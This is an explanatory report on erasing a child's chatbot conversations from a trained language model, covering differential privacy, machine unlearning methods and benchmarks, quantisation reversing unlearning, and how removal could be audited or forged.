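Newer designs train all parts of the model in one run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to let a developer switch off dangerous skills, such as detailed knowledge of virology, for most users. Training on a text labelled as virology always updates a virology module, and in the main experiment it also updated the shared part of the model half the time. With the module switched off, the model performed much like one trained without those texts, at sizes from 50 million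 to 5 billion parameters.

This is good enough for restricting a skill, but the removal is not exact, because the shared part of the model has also learned from the texts. When only some of the texts were labelled, the method removed the skill far better than filtering out the labelled texts did. That is an advantage for children's data, because a company that fails to recognise many of its child users will also have labels for only some of their conversations.

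*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar idea to repeated text, by steering what a model memorises into particular neurons that the developer can remove. In a test on simple stories, removing those neurons raised the model's error on the repeated stories, but only to about 66% of the error of a model that had not memorised them, so some of the memorisation apparently remained.

### Differential privacy

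Differential privacy limits each record's effect during training, before anyone asks for removal. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set W of possible models:

P[A(D) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ W] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can multiply the probability of any result, to a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0, the factor is 1 and the record changes nothing. If ε is 2, the factor is about 7.4. δ (delta) is a small additional allowance, roughly the chance that the limit fails.

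Suppose W contains every model that would reveal one of Hannah's sentences to a classmate who types her name. If training without the sentence had a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model, then with ε = 2, training with it would have at most a 7.4-in-a-million chance, plus δ. The same limit applies to membership inference. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that her sentence was in the data could become at most about 88% sure either way, ignoring δ. Unlike the results of an extraction test, these limits also hold for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

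The training program calculates the change each record would make to the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds up the changes and mixes in random noise, so that nobody can reliably tell whether a particular record contributed.

#### One sequence or one child

Differential privacy protects whatever the developer counts as a record. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words. A child who talks to a chatbot every day soon fills many sequences, so those limits don't apply to the child's conversations as a whole.

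The guarantee for several sequences follows from changing them one at a time. Each change can multiply a probability by up to e², so ten changes can multiply it by up to e^20, and **ε = 2 for one sequence becomes ε = 20 for ten**. The maximum factor grows from 7.4 to about 485 million, and δ grows to almost 0.01. If a leak had a one-in-a-billion chance without the child's data, the guarantee allows it a chance of about one in two with that data. The real risk may be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a risk that high.

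Hannah's 5,000 tokens would fill about five sequences, which gives ε = 10 and a factor of about 22,000. Duplicates also raise ε, because VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the blog post *VaultGemma* that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model's answers will be much like those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If the fact appears in many sequences, the model can generally supply it. The model could therefore reveal a confession that a girl repeats in 20 chats. Sinha and McKenna write that protection for each user would be a better choice where the data can be matched to users, as chats usually can.

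*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways to provide user-level differential privacy. A developer can cap the number of records from each user and set a stricter privacy-loss limit (ε) for each record. With a cap of ten records, ε = 0.2 per record gives ε = 2 per child. Or the developer can limit how much all of a user's records together change the model at each training step. Either way, protecting all of a child's records together requires adding more noise, or training on less of the child's text, than protecting a single sequence.

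#### The loss of quality

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma against an ordinary Google model of the same size, Gemma 3, and against OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the sensible end of a passage (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
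| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma was therefore about as good as an ordinary model from five or six years earlier. But the researchers detected no memorisation when they prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some.

Differential privacy may also make a model produce more false claims. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and prompted it to write about recent AI products. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims were correct. With it, the figure fell to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, about the same as before fine-tuning (32.9%). The models tended to make up details they had failed to learn. A version of Moth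 trained with differential privacy might not reveal Hannah's secret but still give a classmate false information about her family.

VaultGemma still seems to be the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy, and Noor and colleagues used it as their example in November 2026. Google has fine-tuned larger models this way, with several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the company's software for this kind of training.

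Fine-tuning is probably the best stage for a chatbot company to use differential privacy. The company could pretrain normally on text that contains no chats and add the noise only when it trains on conversations. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did little damage to facts a model had already learned. However, the privacy guarantee would cover only the chats, and Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security about its pretraining data.

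### Does differential privacy answer an erasure request?

Bourtoule and colleagues say that differential privacy does not achieve exact unlearning. Exact unlearning requires a record to have no influence on the model, which corresponds to ε = 0, and a model trained with ε = 0 could not learn anything from its data. With any larger ε, Hannah's chats may still have a small effect on Moth.

The law may require less than that. If Moth's owner had trained with a small ε for each user, it could argue that the chance of extracting Hannah's data is insignificant, so under the EDPB's test the weights contain nothing of hers to erase. The argument would be strong at ε = 0.5, where her chats could raise the probability of any output by at most about 65%, plus δ, but weak if the company could guarantee only ε = 2 per sequence. Either way, the company would have to delete her stored chats, and the guarantee,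 like retraining, would not cover what her friends told Moth about her father.

Differential privacy makes it less harmful for a company to refuse retraining, but it does not replace permission for the original training. A parent who refused permission still has a complaint even if nobody can extract a word of the child's conversations, because the company used them to build its product. An order to destroy models developed "in whole or in part" with unlawfully obtained data would also cover a differentially private model.

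### Finding the child's data

To retrain without Hannah's chats, a company has to know which training examples are hers. For SISA, it must know which shard holds her chats, for replay, which training steps used them, and for user-level differential privacy, which records come from the same user. All three methods depend on data lineage, a record of where each training example came from and which models were trained on it.

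This conflicts with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should keep no more personal data than it needs, and so with the practice of separating chats from accounts before training. The GDPR does not settle the conflict in favour of removal. Under Article 11, a company that no longer needs to identify people does not have to keep details that identify them just to comply with the regulation.

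Abdullah X's records need little storage. In the 2.8-billion-parameter test, they took up about 4 megabytes, while one saved copy of the model took 11 gigabytes. But the records list an identifier for every example, and Abdullah X accepts that keeping this list may conflict with a deletion policy even after the text has been deleted.

As one remedy, Abdullah X suggests replacing the identifiers with codes that depend on a secret key. Software would combine Hannah's account number with the key to produce a code such as 7F3A and attach it to her training examples. When she asked for removal, the company would recalculate the code and find those examples. Someone who stole the dataset without the key could not work back from the code to her account. But if the company had already deleted her account number, it could not recalculate the code, even with the key.

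The code still shows which messages came from the same child. The goalkeeper at Larkmoor might mention his position in one chat and his insulin pump in another weeks later, and a shared code would link the two for anyone who read the dataset. The company should therefore keep the codes in a separate file that reviewers cannot open, and destroy the key when it retires the last model trained on the chats. If it never intends to retrain for anyone, it should not keep the codes, because they would put children at risk without helping them.

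## Approximate unlearning and how it is tested

A company that made no plans for removal before training can still edit the finished model. Approximate unlearning changes the weights so that the model behaves roughly as if it had never seen certain data. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the cost as negligible compared with retraining, so Moth's owner could afford to do it for Hannah's chats alone. It is much less certain that the edit would remove what Moth learned from them, because it may only make that information harder to extract.

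### Methods that edit the weights

Researchers call the data that a company wants to remove the forget set, and the data whose effects it wants to keep the retain set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. Instead of adjusting each weight to lower the loss on a text, the company adjusts it to raise the average loss on the forget set F:

L(F, w) = (1/|F|) × Σ ℓ(x, w)

Here w stands for the weights, |F| for the number of texts in the forget set, and ℓ(x, w) for the loss on one text, x. The method has no natural stopping point because the loss can rise without limit. It is 6.9 when the model gives the actual next token a probability of one in a thousand, and 13.8 at one in a million. Most of the words in Hannah's chats are ordinary, so a company that raises the loss too far will have a model that writes nonsense.

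A company can protect the model's other abilities by adding a penalty. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, describe a version called gradient difference, which minimises:

−L(F, w) + L(R, w)

R is the retain set, the text the company wants to keep. The first term rewards errors on Hannah's chats, and the second penalizes errors on R. Another version penalizes any change in the model's predictions on R, whether or not the original predictions were right.

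Negative preference optimisation (NPO) comes from a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of better and worse replies. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps only the worse reply of each pair, so the company treats Hannah's text as something the model should avoid writing. The loss is:

(2/β) × E[log(1 + (p(x)/p₀(x))^β)]

In this formula, p₀(x) and p(x) are the probabilities the original and edited models give to text x, E is the average over the forget set, and β is a number the company chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero, and the method pushes more gently as the text becomes less probable. Suppose every token in a 20-token sentence has become ten times less likely, which makes the whole sentence 10²⁰ times less likely. With β = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used, NPO now pushes on that sentence with about 2% of its original force, while gradient ascent would still push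 with full force. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent, according to *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

A company can also calculate the edit from the difference between two sets of weights. It trains a copy of Moth further on Hannah's chats until the copy fits them too closely, then changes each weight in Moth by as much as that weight changed in the copy, but in the opposite direction. If the extra training raised a weight from 0.40 to 0.43, the company would set that weight to 0.37 in Moth.

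Influence-based methods try to calculate how the weights would differ if Hannah's chats had never been in the dataset. They start with the change her chats would make to each weight, then correct it for how the weights affect one another. The full correction needs a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which is 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers such methods impractical for large language models.

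### Filters and refusals

An output filter blocks certain replies but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Refusal training changes the weights, but only to make the model decline certain questions. For example, Maini and colleagues tested a method that teaches a model to answer "I do not know" when someone asks about a person it should forget. The model may still hold the answer, and a differently worded question may bring it out.

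The more ambitious aim of gradient ascent and the other edits is to make the model unable to produce the information, but a company cannot assume that they achieve this. A model can learn to give Hannah's sentences a low probability while keeping most of what it needs to reconstruct them, in which case the edit has worked much like a refusal.

### Why scattered chats are difficult

Most tests of unlearning use a named target, such as a book or an author. Hannah wants the company to remove everything she contributed to Moth in 20 chats, few of which mention her name. If the company puts all 20 in the forget set, gradient ascent will also make Moth worse at the fractions she asked about. If it includes only the worst passages, it will miss the sentence about her father in the middle of a history question.

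The company would also have to find every version of a story she told more than once. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that when researchers made language models unlearn one example, the models could usually still answer questions about similar ones. In one case the edit went too far, and the model could no longer answer such questions properly.

In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha and Allouah (2026) studied how to choose a forget set when someone asks a model to stop reproducing a song or a book. The forget sets they built by searching for relevant text gave very different results across models, and none suppressed only the requested work. A forget set chosen with knowledge of the final test almost eliminated the requested passages, but it also suppressed many that nobody had asked about. Choosing a forget set should be easier for songs and books than for chats, because anyone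 can look up the words of a song or book.

The choice of retain set matters just as much. Maini and colleagues found that unlearning did the most damage to knowledge close to the forget set and hardly affected general facts. If Moth's owner used encyclopaedia articles as the retain set, they would protect Moth's knowledge of volcanoes but not its ability to talk to other unhappy 13-year-olds. To protect that ability, the owner would need similar chats from other teenagers, and so would have to use more children's conversations to remove one child's.

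NPO reduces the damage but still works on particular strings of words. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, point out that a model that no longer recalls a fact directly can often infer it from related facts. If Moth still connects Hannah with a broken kitchen window, a visit from the police and a month at her aunt's, a user can probably guess that there was a fight without seeing the sentence about it.

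Another weakness of weight subtraction is that it removes too much. A copy of Moth trained on Hannah's chats learns how 13-year-olds write as well as what she said, and the subtraction takes away both. Influence calculations are most accurate when the removed data had only a small effect on the model, so they may be least reliable for the unusual passages it has memorised.

*A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) cites research suggesting that unlearning one person's data can weaken the privacy of others whose data remain.

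### Two benchmarks

Maini and colleagues built TOFU, a benchmark for removing information about individuals. They invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned two small language models on all 4,000. They then tried to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors did not exist, the models could have learned about them only from this data.

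For comparison, the researchers trained models without data on the authors to be forgotten. They measured how much more likely each model was to give true answers than false ones, then tested whether the edited and comparison models differed statistically. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally means that the two models are detectably different. When the researchers tried to remove two authors, all four methods produced p-values below 0.05, even after twice the usual amount of unlearning. When they tried to remove ten or 20, some edited models passed the test but became almost useless, including one that answered a question about an author's plans with "running running running".

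*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a far better result for a later method on the same test, with a p-value of 0.99 for removing two authors. The method trains a second model to remember the unwanted data and subtracts its predictions from those of the original model. Because the original's weights stay the same, the method can score almost perfectly without removing anything from them. The two-author test also covers only 40 questions, and a high p-value means only that the test found no difference between the models, not that none exists.

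MUSE, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, is closer to a real removal request because it uses full texts. For one part, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on BBC news articles, then tried to remove a set of articles containing 0.8 million tokens. The first three columns below measure how closely the model's output matched the correct text, from 0 to 100. The last column shows how well a membership inference test detected the removed articles. In that column, a score near zero is best, a large negative score means that the articles still look like training data, and a large positive score means that they now look suspiciously unlike it.

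| Model | Continues the removed articles | Answers questions about them | Answers questions about the articles it should keep | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty for changed predictions | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.4 |
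| NPO, penalty for changed predictions | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8 |
| Weight subtraction | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | −99.8 |

The retrained model is the benchmark, and it scores above zero because a model can guess some of the text without having seen it. Without a penalty, gradient ascent and NPO removed the articles by making the model unusable. With the penalty, they cut copying by about half, but the membership test could still detect the articles nearly as easily as before. Weight subtraction had almost no effect.

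Hannah's 5,000 tokens are less than a hundredth of that forget set, so removing them would probably do less damage. But a chatbot company might have to make thousands of removals, and when Lee and colleagues made four in a row, the model's remaining abilities tended to decline significantly with each one.

### Does the information leave the weights?

Companies often quantise a model, storing its weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run. Zhang and colleagues found that this can undo unlearning. They used gradient ascent and NPO to unlearn the MUSE texts, with and without penalties. With a penalty, the edited models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits, the figure rose to 83%.

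This happens because the edits change the weights very little. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest step on a coarse scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, a 4-bit scale has steps of 0.1. A weight that was 0.34 before unlearning and 0.32 afterwards becomes 0.3 in both cases, so the rounded model is much the same as if the company had never edited it. With 8 bits, the steps are about 0.006, so the two weights remain different.

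Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by making larger changes to the parts of the model most closely connected with the forget set, but the results depended heavily on the settings. A company that edits Moth should therefore test the version it runs. Otherwise, the model could pass every test at full precision, and the company could then accidentally restore Hannah's sentences by lowering the precision.

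Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a more direct test using sets of 785 facts that nobody could reliably guess from one another, such as the years of historical events. After making a model unlearn all of them, they retaught it four-fifths and asked about the remaining fifth. Relearning some of the facts should not help with the others, so any that came back must still have been in the weights.

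The tests covered gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal signals for chosen topics. After extra training, the model's accuracy on facts learned in pretraining returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved with the same training. This held for all three methods, as long as the unlearning had not seriously harmed the model's other abilities.

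The result was quite different for facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, which were random birth years for invented people. After unlearning by gradient difference or wrong answers, accuracy returned to less than 35% of its original level, and guessing among the four possible answers would account for most of that. RMU again left most of the information in place.

This is fairly good news for Hannah if Moth's owner used her chats only for fine-tuning. But Deeb and Roger tried only one such dataset, and they warn that this dataset may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues also tested unlearning on text that models had learned in fine-tuning, and most of that text could be recovered. The test can also miss information, because if a model stored each fact in a separate part of its weights, relearning some facts might not reveal the rest.

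### Methods and tests since 2025

Newer methods try to make unlearning harder to reverse. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that even a model trained to imitate one that had never been trained on the unwanted data could recover it after a little further training. They had more success when they applied unlearning to a model, added noise to a copy of it, and trained the copy on the edited model's outputs. The copy learns the edited model's behaviour without much of the information that the edit had only suppressed. This is promising for companies that already distil their models, but it takes much more computation than an edit.

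Two papers from May 2026 report further progress. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU's invented authors, though not as well as retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets weaker patterns in a model's internal signals that earlier methods left unchanged. In a test like Deeb and Roger's, models treated this way recovered much less of the removed information.

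Tests have also become harder to pass. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment that restored supposedly forgotten knowledge to its original level without changing any weights, so the weights must still have held it. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) cites evidence that models whose answers suggest they have forgotten something may still have internal representations close to the original ones. In other cases, unlearning had destroyed the representations.

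The early results therefore mostly still hold. Later methods have improved on TOFU's first scores and reduced the recovery of unlearned information that Deeb and Roger measured, but none has been shown to match retraining in general. They have also been tested mostly on books, invented people or dangerous knowledge. A method that reliably removes knowledge of a virus's properties from a model might not remove a 13-year-old's account of her parents' fights.

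### Why the weights cannot prove removal

If Hannah does not trust Moth's owner and asks for proof, showing her the new weights would not be enough. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) observe that the same weights can result from different training data and show how a dishonest company could exploit this.

A training program normally works through the data in batches. It calculates how each example in a batch would change the weights, then applies the average. Suppose Hannah's chat would raise one weight by 0.5, while the two other chats in its batch would raise it by 0.1 and 0. The average is 0.2. Another batch, without her chat, might contain chats that would raise the weight by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That average is also 0.2, so the program would change the weight by the same amount with either batch.

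Matching every weight at once is much harder, but a close match may be enough. Different computers give slightly different results for the same calculation, so an auditor who repeats a training step has to allow a small error. The company could leave the model unchanged, replace each batch in its training log that contained Hannah's chats with a similar one, and present the log as proof that it had retrained without her.

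Thudi and colleagues tried this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They picked batches of 1,000 images at random and kept the best match, which reproduced training steps with an error of about one millionth. Larger batches made the forgery easier, because averages over many examples tend to resemble one another.

Later work makes forgery look less practical. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the errors in existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than the normal differences between repeated calculations, so a careful auditor could detect the forgeries. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, datasets capable of producing a convincing forgery are rare. This makes accidental forgery unlikely, but a dishonest company would search for such a dataset. Even with these results, weights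 alone cannot prove removal, because an honest company and a dishonest one could still hand over identical weights.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove only that it followed a particular procedure, and that someone outside has to be able to check this. To check Hannah's removal, an auditor would probably need:

- a digital fingerprint of the training dataset that the company fixed before she made her request
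- a record of which training examples came from her account
- evidence that the company ran the agreed unlearning program on those examples
- confirmation that the chatbot now uses the resulting weights.

The auditor might not have to read her chats. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. The system includes defences against known forgeries. Hannah could not check such a proof herself, but a regulator could do it for her.

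For approximate methods, even a perfect proof of procedure would not show that the unlearning worked. It could show that Moth's owner ran gradient ascent on all 20 chats as agreed, but not that this removed what Moth had learned from them. To check that, the auditor would also need recovery tests on the model.

### Would a reasonable effort be enough?

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people use "unlearning" for two different goals, removal (certain data did not influence the weights) and suppression (the model does not output certain content). It classes most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression, including those that change the weights through further training.

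Removing information from a model and keeping it out of the model's outputs are separate goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. A suppressed secret may still be in the weights, and a model that never saw a phone number might produce it by chance because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's data. If a user types in that person's address and other details, the model may still reveal something about the person's health, because it has learned from data about similar people.

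The right remedy therefore depends on the complaint. If a company trained on a child's chats without valid consent, suppression may be irrelevant because the wrong was using them. If a law requires the company to remove particular training data, Bogen and colleagues think that a method that doesn't guarantee removal probably would not comply. They doubt that unlearning will ever fully comply.

Their paper also contains much of the case for a more forgiving standard. They consider it extreme to destroy a whole model because one person asks for erasure. They expect regulators to judge suppression by whether the company made a proportionate effort and how hard the information is to extract. They compare this with a 2019 ruling on search engines by the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court required Google to remove links from its European results and, where necessary, to "effectively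 prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" European users from reaching them by searching for the person's name. It did not require Google to delete the underlying information.

Supporters of approximate methods can also argue that the EDPB's test depends on how likely extraction is, so a company might satisfy it without removing every trace. Deeb and Roger, whose results are among the most damaging to these methods, accept that making dangerous knowledge hard enough to reach may sometimes be sufficient. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that auditors generally have no retrained model to compare with the edited one, but could instead check statistically whether the edited model's outputs still depend on the information it was supposed to lose. Under certain conditions, passing that check implies that the edited model is close to a retrained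 one.

These arguments are persuasive for a company that edits its model carefully, tests it in the form it will run, and keeps control of the weights. They are weak for a company that runs gradient ascent for an hour and treats the job as done, because a procedure that can leave 83% of the information recoverable is hardly a reasonable effort. The comparison with Google is also limited. A search engine points to pages that other people have published, often lawfully, while Moth's owner collected Hannah's messages itself and chose to train on them, so it is fair to expect more of Moth's owner than of Google.

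### One request, three standards

Suppose Moth's owner used Hannah's 20 chats only in fine-tuning. The owner edits the weights using NPO and a penalty, adds a filter for her name, tests the result, and then deletes the stored copies. Whether this is enough depends on the standard applied.

**No trace** means that Moth has the same statistical distribution as if it had been trained without her chats. The company fails this standard, or at least cannot show that it has met it. The NPO edit starts from weights that her chats helped to form, and nobody has proved that it produces the same distribution as retraining without them.

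**No measurable trace** means that agreed tests cannot distinguish the edited model from one that was never trained on her chats. If Moth predicted her log 2 percentage points better than the company could otherwise explain, that gap should shrink to about zero. Moth should not end up predicting her log 10 points worse than expected, because someone with a draft of one of her messages could then tell that Moth had been edited to remove it.

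An average can also hide the fact that Moth still remembers the sentence that matters most. If Moth still predicted 100 of Hannah's 5,000 tokens 50 points too well and the rest normally, the average gap would be only 1 point. The company should therefore test each passage separately, and repeat the tests after quantisation and after further training. Moth might pass, since fine-tuned information seems easier to remove, but it could fail a better test a year later.

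**No harmful output** means that people who use Moth do not receive her private information. If testers made 300,000 varied attempts and none revealed anything, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 similar attempts would succeed. The company could meet this standard with a good filter and no unlearning, as long as nobody else had the weights.

The three standards do not simply run from strict to lenient, as the table shows.

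| What the company does | No trace | No measurable trace | No harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a filter | Fails | Fails if testers can examine the model | May pass while the company controls the model |
| Trains the model to refuse | Fails | Probably fails | May pass, but rewording may defeat it |
| Edits the weights | Cannot show that it passes | Depends on the tests | May pass |
| Retrains without her chats | Passes | Passes | May still fail |

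Retraining can fail the last standard because Hannah's friend also told Moth about the smashed plates, or because Moth guesses correctly about her family. If Hannah mainly fears that a classmate will learn about the fights, an edited model with a filter could serve her better than a retrained model without one. If she objects that the company used her chats at all, only retraining answers her complaint.

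Moth's owner could edit the model and add the filter within the month the GDPR normally allows, then leave her chats out when it trains the next version from scratch. This would protect her from a leak fairly soon and remove her contribution later, provided the company retires the old model and has never published its weights.
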